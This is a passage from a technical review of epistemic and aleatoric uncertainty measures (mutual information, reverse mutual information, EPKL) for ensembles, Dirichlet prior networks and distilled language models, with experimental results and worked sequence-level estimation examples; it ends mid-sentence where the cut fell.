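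MI must rise when the posterior spreads out around the same mean, although the paper also states that MI violates the requirement about spreading. MI is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the expected entropy of the members. Spreading the posterior this way leaves the first term unchanged and lowers the second, because entropy is concave. The paper's example compares posteriors with different means, 0.7 and 0.5, and even there MI is larger for the wider one.

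Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the parts should add up to the total. Before any data arrives, an ideal total and an ideal epistemic part would both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, their difference is zero, so an additive split would leave no aleatoric uncertainty even for a fair coin. The difference rises towards the true aleatoric value as data accumulates, so before reaching that value it is at best a lower bound. The additive split in the grid avoids this problem because its aleatoric part describes the predicting model rather than the randomness of the coin.

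### Comparisons on ImageNet

Schweighofer and colleagues compared the standard and pairwise measures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the scores to distinguish ImageNet's ordinary test images from those in ImageNet-O, which come from outside the training distribution, and those in ImageNet-A, which are natural photographs that mislead classifiers. They obtained their models in four ways: a Monte Carlo sampler over network weights, dropout, an ensemble that varied only the last layer, and a set of different pretrained networks.

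The pairwise total was never worse than the standard total, but its largest lead in AUROC was 0.010. The epistemic parts differed more:

| Source of the models | ImageNet-O: MI | ImageNet-O: EPKL | ImageNet-A: MI | ImageNet-A: EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampler | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Dropout | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
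| Different pretrained networks | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

EPKL had its largest lead with the last-layer ensemble on ImageNet-A, but both totals reached 0.819 there, slightly better than EPKL's score for the epistemic part alone. With different pretrained networks, EPKL was level with MI on ImageNet-O and behind it on ImageNet-A. The comparison therefore favours EPKL mainly for ensembles built around one network. It does not include RMI as a separate score.

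### Matching the measure to the predicting model

The later study by Schweighofer and colleagues covers the whole grid. They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of four image datasets: CIFAR10, CIFAR100, SVHN (house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet. One task was selective prediction, in which the system answers only the inputs with the lowest uncertainty scores. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of answered inputs rose from half to all of them, and summarized the curve by the area under it. The figures below are averages over the four datasets, in per cent:

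| Score | One fixed model predicts | The averaged prediction is used |
|---|---|---|
| Given-model total | 88.24 | 89.46 |
| Shared total of the averaged-model and pairwise measures | 88.22 | 90.30 |
| Standard total | 88.12 | 90.23 |
| MI | 88.12 | 90.07 |
| EPKL | 87.85 | 89.78 |
| RMI | 87.60 | 89.52 |
| Random order | 79.67 | 83.02 |

Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the measure should match the predicting model. The table supports this much more strongly for the averaged prediction than for a fixed model. When the averaged prediction gives the answers, the shared total scores 0.84 points higher than the given-model total. When one fixed model gives them, the given-model total scores only 0.02 points higher, far less than the standard deviation of about 0.1 across five runs. The standard total and the shared total differ by 0.07 to 0.10 points. All of these scores are far better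 than a random order, and RMI alone is the weakest of the six in the first column and close to the weakest in the second.

The advice to match the measure to the predicting model also depends on how one obtains the ensemble. Schweighofer and colleagues repeated the test with dropout and with the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of one trained network and draws models from it. With both methods, measures based on the original network worked best even when the averaged prediction gave the answers. For dropout, the given-model total scored 87.35 in that case and the shared total 86.81. They suggest that these methods only draw models close to the original network, so that network has the most influence on the results. Ensembles made by fine-tuning a single language model might behave the same way, but the researchers did not test them in this experiment.

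### Detecting unfamiliar images

Epistemic uncertainty should be high for inputs unlike the training data, so many researchers expect measures of it to detect such inputs best. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with 16 pairings of a familiar and an unfamiliar dataset. An epistemic measure came first in only one, Tiny-ImageNet with SVHN. The standard total and the total shared by the averaged-model and pairwise measures scored best on average. The team suggests that the datasets may contain little noise, in which case high entropy is itself a sign of an unfamiliar image.

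The result was different for milder changes. When the unfamiliar images were corrupted versions of CIFAR10 pictures, epistemic measures did better than the others at intermediate levels of corruption and equally well at the highest level. Kotelevskii and Panov found a similar pattern with ensembles of 20 networks. For networks trained on CIFAR100, their epistemic scores had an average AUROC of 0.776 for detecting blurred CIFAR100 images, compared with 0.714 for the aleatoric scores. For detecting SVHN images, the figures were 0.740 for the epistemic scores and 0.849 for the aleatoric scores. The ensemble's predictions remain a reasonable approximation of the truth for blurred images, which still belong to the known classes, but not for SVHN's house numbers, which belong to none of them.

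Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well the measures detect images altered to make one of the networks misclassify them. Total and aleatoric measures were again the best against a simple one-step attack. A stronger attack made the network more confident in its wrong answers, so its entropy fell below that for the original images. Entropy therefore failed to detect the attack, and epistemic measures performed best.

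Kotelevskii and Panov's aleatoric and total scores were usually better than their epistemic scores at finding misclassified images. On ordinary CIFAR10 images, the three were almost equal, at 0.945, 0.948 and 0.947. After the researchers shuffled some of the labels, the aleatoric and total scores were both 0.810 and the epistemic score was 0.744.

### Choosing new training examples

In active learning, a program picks which unlabelled examples people should label next, then retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. MI has a direct justification here because, unlike RMI and EPKL, it is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model from learning the label. Houlsby and colleagues proposed it for this purpose.

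Schweighofer and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They began with 20 labelled images, trained five small networks in each round, and added the five images with the highest scores. RMI and EPKL were the weakest criteria. MI was the best epistemic measure, but the standard total and the total that includes RMI did equally well. Random selection beat every measure until the training set had about 100 images. Schweighofer and colleagues don't explain why RMI and EPKL did poorly. One possible reason is that neither measure has an upper limit, so a single network that assigns an extremely small probability to some class can give an image a very high score.

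A second test used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, starting with 1,000 labelled images and adding 15 per round. All three epistemic measures did worse than the standard total and the expected entropy of the members. They matched random selection up to about 1,500 labelled images and did slightly worse after that. This contradicts the common view that active learning needs a separate epistemic score, though both datasets are simple and the networks were small.

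### Whether the two parts can be told apart

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is useful only if the two parts respond to different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, NeurIPS 2024) tested this for a wide range of estimators and found that the two estimates were highly correlated.

Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues show that the epistemic and aleatoric parts can change together or fail to change. They trained ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on MNIST and CIFAR10, using between 1 and 100 per cent of the training images. The epistemic part fell as the training data increased, as it should. But in three of four cases the aleatoric part fell too, although the randomness of the data had not changed. Reducing the images to as few as 3 by 3 pixels made the classifiers much less accurate, yet the epistemic part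 generally stayed very low. When classifiers trained on rectangles were given irregular polygons, almost all of the added uncertainty was epistemic with the Laplace approximation, while both parts rose with the ensemble.

Two measures that rank familiar inputs similarly may rank unfamiliar ones differently. Schweighofer and colleagues compared how the measures ranked images for networks trained on CIFAR10. On CIFAR10 test images, MI, RMI and EPKL gave very similar rankings, partly because EPKL is the sum of the other two. On photographs from LSUN, an unfamiliar dataset, most correlations between measures were low, although these three still agreed more than most. The correlations also depended on how the ensemble was built. With the Laplace approximation, the total and aleatoric measures remained highly correlated even on the LSUN images.

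## Closed-form measures from a Dirichlet distribution

An ensemble needs several passes for every prediction, often through several networks. A single network can instead output a probability distribution over next-token distributions, and formulas then give the measures for one token. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has a positive parameter aₖ for each of the K tokens. Its density at a next-token distribution π is proportional to the product of πₖ^(aₖ − 1) over all tokens.

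Let a₀ be the sum of the parameters. The mean of the Dirichlet gives token k a probability of aₖ/a₀ and serves as the averaged prediction. For a given mean, the larger a₀ is, the more closely the draws cluster around it. With two tokens, parameters (7, 3) and (70, 30) both give the first token a mean probability of 0.7, but the standard deviation of that probability is 0.14 with (7, 3) and 0.05 with (70, 30).

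### Formulas for one token

The formulas use the digamma function ψ, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, which is close to log x for large x. The expected value of log πₖ is ψ(aₖ) − ψ(a₀). The expected value of πₖ log πₖ is (aₖ/a₀)[ψ(aₖ + 1) − ψ(a₀ + 1)], because multiplying the density by πₖ gives another Dirichlet with aₖ raised by one. Three quantities follow:

Expected entropy = Σ (aₖ/a₀) [ψ(a₀ + 1) − ψ(aₖ + 1)]

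Entropy of the averaged prediction = − Σ (aₖ/a₀) log (aₖ/a₀)

Total of the averaged-model and pairwise measures = Σ (aₖ/a₀) [ψ(a₀) − ψ(aₖ)]

MI, RMI and EPKL are differences between these quantities, as they are for an ensemble. In EPKL, the total minus the expected entropy, the digamma terms cancel because ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x:

EPKL = Σ (aₖ/a₀)(1/aₖ − 1/a₀) = (K − 1)/a₀

For the parameters (7, 3), the expected entropy is 0.564 nats, the entropy of the averaged prediction 0.611 and the total 0.664. MI is therefore 0.047, RMI 0.053 and EPKL 0.100, which is 1/10 as the short formula requires. The table adds some other cases, in nats:

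| Parameters | a₀ | Expected entropy | MI | RMI | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 10 | 0.564 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| (70, 30) | 100 | 0.606 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 tokens, each 1 | 50,000 | 10.397 | 0.423 | 0.577 | 1.000 |
| 50,000 tokens, each 0.0002 | 10 | 2.929 | 7.891 | 4,992 | 5,000 |

Raising a₀ tenfold reduces EPKL to a tenth and leaves the averaged prediction unchanged. With 50,000 tokens, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, the same a₀ of 10 gives an EPKL of 5,000 nats instead of 0.1. Each draw then concentrates on a few tokens and gives most of the others almost no probability, so two draws rarely agree. MI remains moderate because it cannot exceed log K, here 10.8 nats.

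Each token contributes (1 − aₖ/a₀)/a₀ to EPKL, which is nearly 1/a₀ for every improbable token and close to zero for a token that is almost certain to come next. In a large vocabulary, EPKL therefore mostly reflects disagreement about tokens that the model would hardly ever produce. EPKL does not depend on the averaged prediction, so for a fixed vocabulary it ranks inputs only by a₀. Neither a₀ nor EPKL is comparable between models with different vocabularies.

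### Training a network to output a Dirichlet

Such networks, called prior networks, can keep the architecture of an ordinary classifier, which computes a raw score, or logit, zₖ for each class. Setting aₖ = exp(zₖ) makes the mean of the Dirichlet equal to the softmax output, since softmax divides these exponentials by their sum. The Dirichlet also depends on the sum itself, a₀, which softmax discards.

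Ordinary training does not determine this sum. Adding 2.303, the logarithm of 10, to both logits turns the parameters (7, 3) into (70, 30). The predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same, but EPKL falls to a tenth of its value. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that a loss that depends only on the mean cannot determine the Dirichlet, because many Dirichlets have the same mean. When they trained a small network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples with such a loss, the estimated parameters varied widely between runs.

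Prior networks therefore need a further training signal. *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) describes a loss with two parts, one for familiar inputs and one for inputs from outside the training distribution. For classification, a common target for a familiar input is a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 1 + ν for the correct class and 1 for every other class, where ν is a large number the researcher chooses. For an unfamiliar input, all target parameters are 1, which makes every distribution over the classes equally likely.

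The choice of ν then largely determines the result. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that under a widely used form of this loss, the best possible network gives each class a parameter of 1 plus ν times its true probability. The sum a₀ is then K + ν for every familiar input, however much training data there is. For the ten classes of CIFAR10, they tested values of ν from 10, which corresponds to an EPKL of 0.45 nats, to 10,000, which corresponds to 0.0009 nats. In their experiments, MI stayed almost constant as the training set grew and accuracy rose, although more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty.

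Such networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs, because training makes a₀ large for familiar ones. Shen and colleagues compare them to detectors that use the same sum of exponentials but don't present it as a measure of uncertainty. As a remedy, they train the Dirichlet on disagreement between actual models. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, networks trained on ensembles or on models fitted to random subsets of the data generally did better than other Dirichlet networks at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying misclassified ones.

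### Distilling an ensemble over a large vocabulary

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another model or an ensemble. A student distilled from an ensemble usually learns only the average of the members' predictions, which doesn't show how much the members disagree. Ensemble distribution distillation treats the members' predictions as draws from a Dirichlet distribution and trains the student to output parameters that make those draws likely.

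Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) explain in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* that training a student with the Dirichlet likelihood works poorly when there are many classes. Suppose the student starts with all parameters equal to 1 for a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, and the ensemble gives one token a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the others. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the gradient has a size of about 1 for the likely token's logit and about 1 in total for the other tokens' logits. With the Dirichlet likelihood, their formula gives about 11 for the likely token and 8.6 for each of the others, or roughly 345,000 in all. Training then concentrates on tiny probabilities that barely affect the output.

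Ryabinin and colleagues replace the members' predictions with a single target Dirichlet. Its mean is the averaged prediction, and its sum comes from the ensemble's RMI:

a₀ = (K − 1)/(2 × RMI)

This formula inverts an approximation that holds when the parameters are large. For (7, 3), the approximation gives an RMI of 0.050 instead of 0.053. They then add 1 to every parameter to stabilize training and minimize the KL divergence from the student's Dirichlet to the target. They could not get training to start converging on their large tasks with the likelihood loss or with the KL divergence in the other direction.

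They tested the method on ten English–German translation models with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. The student scored 29.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 28.8 for a single model and 30.1 for the ensemble. They also used RMI to detect unusual inputs. For sentences with shuffled words, the student's AUROC was 0.971, almost the same as the ensemble's 0.974. The student did better than the ensemble on transcribed speech (0.785 against 0.737), but worse when a system that expects English was given sentences in German (0.709 against 0.824) or French (0.601 against 0.736).

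In a test on ImageNet, RMI had an AUROC of 0.627 for the unfamiliar images of ImageNet-O when computed from the ensemble, 0.629 from the target Dirichlets, and only 0.532 from the student. The target Dirichlets described the ensemble well enough for this task, but the student did not learn to predict them for unfamiliar images, so some of the information may be lost in training the student.

### Distilling the logits instead

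Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, avoid the difficulties with small probabilities by modelling the ensemble members' logits. At each step, their student predicts a centre and a spread for every token's logit, using either a Gaussian or a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. The uncertainty measures then have no simple formulas, so one draws sets of logits, converts each set to probabilities and treats the results as an ensemble. This takes little computation because the network runs only once per step.

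Their main experiment used English–German translation models trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs. The teacher was a snapshot ensemble, five versions of a model saved at different points in one extended training run. The students with Laplace outputs had 77.8 million parameters, compared with 304.5 million for five separate models, and reached a BLEU score of 27.1, against 26.7 for those five models together. The table gives the AUROC of MI for distinguishing ordinary news sentences from three other kinds of text:

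| Source of the uncertainty score | Medical text | Reddit comments | Wikipedia articles about Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained models | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.440 |
| Snapshot ensemble (teacher) | 0.626 | 0.631 | 0.474 |
| Dirichlet student | 0.571 | 0.656 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian student | 0.717 | 0.640 | 0.440 |
| Laplace student | 0.731 | 0.668 | 0.488 |

The Laplace student beat its own teacher on all three datasets, so copying the teacher's uncertainty more faithfully cannot fully explain its results. Fathullah and colleagues also fitted Laplace distributions to the logits of the five separate models, without a student. This raised the AUROC from 0.619 to 0.721 for medical text and from 0.440 to 0.554 for the Kyoto articles, but lowered it from 0.637 to 0.561 for Reddit comments. Much of the gain on the first two therefore seems to come from the assumed shape of the distribution.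 Output length also matters, because the separate models' total uncertainty was lower for longer outputs, which makes long sentences look safe even when they are unfamiliar. The Laplace student's total uncertainty was almost unrelated to length.

A larger English–Russian experiment, with 58 million sentence pairs, gave similar results. The Laplace student's AUROC was 0.634 for medical text, 0.702 for Reddit and 0.702 for the Kyoto articles, compared with 0.532, 0.690 and 0.603 for five separate models.

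*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) returned to the Dirichlet for a large language model, Mistral 7B, but only to classify texts. One teacher was an ensemble of 10 to 20 prompts, and the student ran 11 to 36 times faster. After training on Amazon reviews, the student detected YouTube comments by MI about as well as the teacher did, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.89. But a student that ranks inputs well can still attribute their uncertainty to the wrong source. The average MI for those comments fell from 0.08 nats in the teacher to 0.03 in the student, while the expected entropy rose from 0.17 to 0.57.

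### From one token to a whole text

When a student translates a sentence, it outputs a separate Dirichlet at each step, given the tokens so far. These Dirichlets do not show how a model's errors at different steps are related. Suppose a text has two tokens, each either A or B, and at both steps half of the plausible models give A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The same models may favour A both times, or a model's preference at the first step may be unrelated to its preference at the second. The distribution over predictions at each step is identical in the two cases, but the uncertainty about the whole text is not:

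| Relation between the two steps | Averaged probability of AA | MI | RMI | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same models favour A both times | 0.41 | 0.514 | 1.243 | 1.758 |
| The preferences are unrelated | 0.25 | 0.736 | 1.022 | 1.758 |

EPKL is equal here only because the second prediction does not depend on the first token. In real text it does, so the measures also vary with the model that generates the earlier tokens. Malinin and Gales define their measures for whole sequences assuming that one model produces every token, but multiplying the mean predictions of successive Dirichlets amounts to drawing a new model at each step.

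Even with that assumption, the formulas do not give an exact value for a text, because each possible beginning has its own Dirichlet and the number of beginnings grows exponentially with length. We still have to sample texts and add up the values along them, as in a chain-rule estimate, but the Dirichlet removes the need to run an ensemble at each step.

### Reading a Dirichlet off ordinary logits

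Some recent methods skip the special training and treat a language model's existing logits as Dirichlet parameters. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called LogTokU. When a Llama 2 model was asked to name a president, its most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because many answers are correct. LogTokU is meant to distinguish this case from one where the model doesn't know the answer.

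LogTokU takes the K largest logits at a step and uses them as a₁ to a_K without exponentiating them. Its aleatoric part is the expected entropy from the formula above. Its epistemic part is K divided by the sum of all aₖ + 1, so larger logits mean less epistemic uncertainty. To score an answer, Ma and colleagues multiply the two parts for each token and average the resulting reliability over the least reliable tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, the score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.024 to 0.075 higher than token entropy's across all six Llama models tested.

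Their justification is that logits accumulate evidence during training. Suppose a model has seen one question three times, with the answers a, b and c, and another question 3,000 times, with the same three answers equally often. The probabilities are the same for both questions, but they expect the logits to be larger for the second. They acknowledge that adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, but argue that training still constrains the scale because the loss can be rewritten as an evidential loss plus a term that restrains the logits.

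However, rewriting the loss does not change its gradient. For each logit, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target probability, as Ryabinin and colleagues derive. These differences sum to zero across the vocabulary, so the loss never directly raises or lowers all the logits together. Once the model gives a, b and c a third each, further examples in the same proportions produce an average gradient of zero, and no evidence needs to accumulate. Fathullah and colleagues subtract a common constant from each member's logits before distillation because members can differ in this constant while making identical predictions.

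The example that Ma and colleagues use to illustrate the constant also shows a mismatch between the Dirichlet distribution and the model's predictions. The logits (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.37 nats. When the logits are used as Dirichlet parameters, the first token's mean probability is 0.53 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second, and the expected entropy is 0.68 nats for both. The aleatoric part therefore describes a nearly even choice, although the model gives the first token a probability of 0.88. The epistemic part is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second, although the model's predictions are the same.

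The size of the logits may still be informative in practice. Every input passes through the same weights, and familiar inputs may produce larger logits as a side effect of training. The TruthfulQA results are compatible with this, but they do not isolate the effect of logit size, since LogTokU also changes the entropy formula and ignores most of the vocabulary. A direct test would subtract a constant, such as the average logit, from all the logits at each step and check whether LogTokU keeps its advantage over entropy.

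*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses logits as Dirichlet parameters. It trains a proxy to reproduce the responses of a model whose logits are hidden, then takes the proxy's largest logits as the parameters. The hidden model's responses depend only on its probabilities, which stay the same if a constant is added to all its logits. The proxy therefore can't learn the overall level of those logits from the responses, and the overall level of its own logits can only reflect a property of the proxy.

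A separate classifier trained on tokens labelled as certain or uncertain can also output a Dirichlet. *UT-ACA* (2026) includes one that uses the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B as one of the baselines for its own detector. This classifier reached a mean accuracy of 70.9 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for a baseline that used the spread of the ten largest logits. The classifier's score was the Dirichlet's mean probability for the class "uncertain", which does not depend on a₀ being a measure of evidence.

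## Why reverse mutual information can be estimated from generated sequences

A measure for a whole text is an average over more texts than anyone can enumerate, so one has to estimate it from a sample, whether the next-token distributions come from an ensemble or from a Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales also required the estimate to need no computation beyond what an ensemble already does to produce its output. They showed that the entropy of the averaged prediction and RMI meet this requirement, and argued that MI and EPKL do not. Their argument about MI and EPKL holds for ensembles that average their predictions token by token, but not for ensembles in which a single member generates each text.

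### Two estimates of entropy

The joint-sequence estimate of entropy is the Monte Carlo estimate described earlier, here with S texts sampled from the averaged prediction:

H(p̄) ≈ −(1/S) Σₛ log p̄(yₛ)

It uses one number per step, the probability of the token that appears in the text.

The chain-rule estimate relies on an identity. The entropy of a text is the sum, over all steps, of the expected entropy of the next token:

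H(p̄) = Σₗ E[H(p̄(· | cₗ))]

Here cₗ is the sequence of tokens before step l, and E is the average over prefixes sampled from p̄. One samples S texts as before, computes the entropy of the full next-token distribution at each step, and sums these entropies over each text. Both estimates are unbiased.

At a step where two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the joint-sequence estimate records 0.105 nats if the likelier token is sampled and 2.303 if the other one is. The chain-rule estimate records 0.325 nats in either case. Because it averages over the possible tokens at each step, Malinin and Gales expect it to be more stable with few texts. The joint-sequence estimate is more sensitive to the particular texts in the sample. With a single text, it measures how improbable that text is, which is useful for judging whether the text contains an error. Tokens that were likely but do not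 appear in the text affect only the chain-rule estimate.

The two estimates also differ in how much storage they need. For a text of 50 tokens, five ensemble members and a vocabulary of 32,000, the joint-sequence estimate needs 250 probabilities and the chain-rule estimate needs 8 million. Someone who can see only the probabilities of generated tokens has to use the joint-sequence estimate.

The chain-rule estimate usually varies less than the joint-sequence estimate, but not always. For example, a model might start 90 per cent of its texts with one token, followed by any of nine equally likely tokens, and the other 10 per cent with a different token that has only one possible continuation. All ten possible texts have a probability of 0.1, so the joint-sequence estimate is always 2.303 nats, the exact entropy. The chain-rule estimate is 2.522 nats for a text with the common start and 0.325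 nats for the one with the rare start. Its average is also 2.303 nats, but its standard deviation for one text is 0.66 nats. It varies because it averages the surprise at each step over the possible next tokens, and only the actual surprises at the two steps add up to the same number for every text.

### Which texts each measure needs

All three epistemic measures are averages of a logarithm of a probability ratio, but they take the average over texts from different sources:

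| Measure | Source of the texts | Quantity to average |
|---|---|---|
| MI | Each member m in turn | log [pₘ(y) / p̄(y)] |
| EPKL | Each member m in turn | log [pₘ(y) / pₙ(y)], over all members n |
| RMI | The averaged prediction | log [p̄(y) / pₘ(y)], over all members m |

Many ensembles generate text by averaging the members' next-token distributions at each step and choosing a token from the average, so no text comes from an individual member. Estimating MI or EPKL directly would require every member to generate its own texts, which would serve no other purpose. RMI can be estimated using only the texts that the ensemble generates anyway. The members' probabilities for these texts have also been computed already, because every member runs at every step. This is why Malinin and Gales describe RMI as available "for free".

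The same texts can be used to estimate the total uncertainty in the averaged-model measure, by averaging their surprisal under all members. They are also the right sample for estimating its aleatoric part.

### The algorithm and its cost

The following procedure estimates the total and both of its parts when p̄ is the mean of the members' probabilities for whole texts:

1. Pick a member at random, with equal probability for each, and let it generate a complete text y by ordinary sampling. Repeat this until there are S texts.
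2. Score each text with the other M − 1 members. The generating member's probabilities are known from step 1.
3. For each text, compute the surprise under the averaged prediction, −log p̄(y), where p̄(y) is the mean of the M probabilities.
4. For each text, compute the mean surprise under the members, −(1/M) Σₘ log pₘ(y).
5. Average the results of step 3 over the texts to estimate the entropy, and average those of step 4 to estimate the total. The difference between the two averages is the estimate of RMI.

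In step 1, picking a member and generating the whole text from it gives a draw from p̄, because p̄ weights each member's probability for a text by 1/M. The sampling must use the members' unmodified distributions. Lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, or cutting off improbable tokens changes the distribution the texts come from. In step 3, the probabilities of long texts are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so programs subtract the largest log-probability from each log-probability before exponentiating.

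This takes S generations and S(M − 1) scoring passes. With five members and ten texts of 50 tokens each, generation takes 500 passes and scoring takes 40. An ensemble that averages at every step runs all five members for each token, so generating the same ten texts takes 2,500 passes, but estimating RMI then requires no further passes. A direct estimate of MI would require another ten texts from individual members, which would add 500 passes to generate and 40 to score.

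### Two members and two steps

A small example lets us check these estimates against exact values. Each text has two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. Member 1 starts with A with probability 0.9, and member 2 starts with B with probability 0.9. After its more likely first token, each member gives C a probability of 0.9. After the other first token, it gives C and D a probability of 0.5 each.

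| Text | Member 1 | Member 2 | Averaged prediction | Surprise under the average | Mean surprise under the members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.844 | 1.603 | 0.759 |
| AD | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2.659 | 2.702 | 0.043 |
| BC | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.844 | 1.603 | 0.759 |
| BD | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 2.659 | 2.702 | 0.043 |

Weighting the last three columns by the averaged prediction gives an entropy of 1.098 nats, a total of 1.757 and an RMI of 0.659. Each member has an entropy of 0.687 nats, so MI is 1.098 − 0.687 = 0.411. EPKL is 1.757 − 0.687 = 1.070, which equals the sum of MI and RMI.

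With only one text, the standard deviation is 0.63 nats for the entropy estimate, 0.38 for the estimate of the total, and 0.25 for the RMI estimate. The RMI estimate varies least because a text that is improbable under the average also tends to be improbable under the members, so much of the noise cancels. Estimating the entropy and the total from separate texts would give their difference a standard deviation of 0.74, so it is better to subtract the two surprises text by text.

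The chain-rule estimate of RMI adds up the next-token RMI along each text. At the first step, the divergence from the averaged prediction to either member is 0.511 nats. After A, the averaged prediction gives C a probability of 0.43/0.50 = 0.86. The divergence is then 0.008 nats to member 1 and 0.288 nats to member 2, with a mean of 0.148. The two steps again sum to 0.659 nats. The result is the same after B by symmetry, so this estimate has no sampling error in this example.

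### The shortcut for mutual information

Malinin and Gales also give an approximation of MI that takes less computation. The chain rule splits MI into next-token divergences from each member to the averaged prediction, where the beginnings of the texts must come from that same member. The approximation instead takes the beginnings from the averaged prediction and weights all members equally at every step. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that it does not converge to MI, however many texts one samples, and that the corresponding approximation of EPKL does not converge to EPKL.

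In the example, the first step contributes 0.368 nats, which is correct because no tokens come before it. After A, the divergence to the averaged prediction is 0.007 nats from member 1 and 0.365 from member 2. The shortcut uses their plain mean, 0.186, which gives a total of 0.554 nats instead of 0.411.

The shortcut is wrong because it weights the members equally at every step, ignoring the evidence from earlier tokens about which member generated the text. Nine out of ten texts that begin with A come from member 1, so member 2's unusual prediction after A should have a weight of only 0.1. The correct contribution of the second step is 0.9 × 0.007 + 0.1 × 0.365 = 0.043 nats, and adding this to 0.368 gives the true value of 0.411.

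The result also depends on the formula used for the next-token term. If the term is the entropy of the averaged next-token prediction minus the mean entropy of the members, the second step contributes 0.405 − 0.509 = −0.104 nats, and the total is 0.264 nats. The two formulas agree only if the averaged next-token prediction is the equally weighted mean of the members' predictions. An ensemble that averages this way at each step gives C a probability of 0.7 after A, and the shortcut then gives 0.470 nats. For EPKL, the shortcut gives 1.099 nats instead of 1.070, a much smaller error.

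For long texts the discrepancy can become very large. Suppose the two members make the same predictions as in the earlier one-token example at each of 50 steps, whatever came before: 0.9 and 0.1 for one member, and 0.5 each for the other. The MI is 0.102 nats per step, so the shortcut gives about 5.1 nats, although the MI of a whole text cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, for two members. The shortcut's value is therefore not the text's mutual information, though it may still rank inputs usefully because it measures average disagreement along the text.

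### Estimates of RMI are never negative

A KL divergence is never negative, but an estimate of it can be when the sampled texts are more probable under the second distribution than under the first. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that negative estimates cause trouble in training methods that rely on the divergence being non-negative. In the two-step example, the text AC gives an estimate of log (0.43/0.81) = −0.633 nats for the divergence from the averaged prediction to member 1.

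The joint-sequence estimate of RMI avoids this problem even with a single text. For a text y, let rₘ be the ratio pₘ(y) / p̄(y). The mean of these ratios over the members is 1, because p̄(y) is the mean of the members' probabilities. The text's contribution to RMI is

−(1/M) Σₘ log rₘ

The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the mean of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the mean:

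(1/M) Σₘ log rₘ ≤ log [(1/M) Σₘ rₘ] = log 1 = 0

The contribution is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if all members give the text the same probability. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities to their geometric mean. For AC, these means are 0.43 and 0.201, so the contribution is 0.759.

The proof does not require the text to come from the averaged prediction, so the result also holds for reference translations and texts produced by a search procedure, although averaging over such texts does not estimate RMI. If an ensemble averages next-token distributions instead, one can apply the same inequality at each step and add the results. Malinin and Gales call each generated token's contribution the mean negative pointwise mutual information and also use it to look for errors in individual words.

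Reinforcement learning software often uses a correction proposed by John Schulman to keep estimates of a single KL divergence non-negative. The correction adds q(y)/p(y) − 1 to the logarithm of p(y)/q(y). For RMI, the correction for member m would be rₘ − 1, and these corrections add up to exactly zero over the members. Averaging over the whole ensemble therefore keeps the estimate non-negative without an added term.

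### Mutual information from the same texts

The algorithm above makes the case for RMI less clear-cut, because it generates each text from one randomly chosen member, and MI and EPKL require texts from individual members. One can therefore estimate MI by averaging log [pₘ(y) / p̄(y)], where m is the member that generated the text. This takes no more generations or scoring passes than estimating RMI.

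A better estimate takes account of all members. Given only the text, the probability that member m wrote it is rₘ/M. Averaging the logarithm over the members with these weights gives

MI ≈ (1/S) Σₛ (1/M) Σₘ rₘ log rₘ

where the ratios rₘ belong to text yₛ. The method is a form of importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another by reweighting them. Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, published an algorithm that reduces to this formula. EPKL follows by adding each text's contributions to MI and RMI.

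In the two-step example, AC and BC each contribute 0.471 nats to MI, and AD and BD each contribute 0.041. Weighted by the averaged prediction, they give the correct value of 0.411. The estimates compare as follows:

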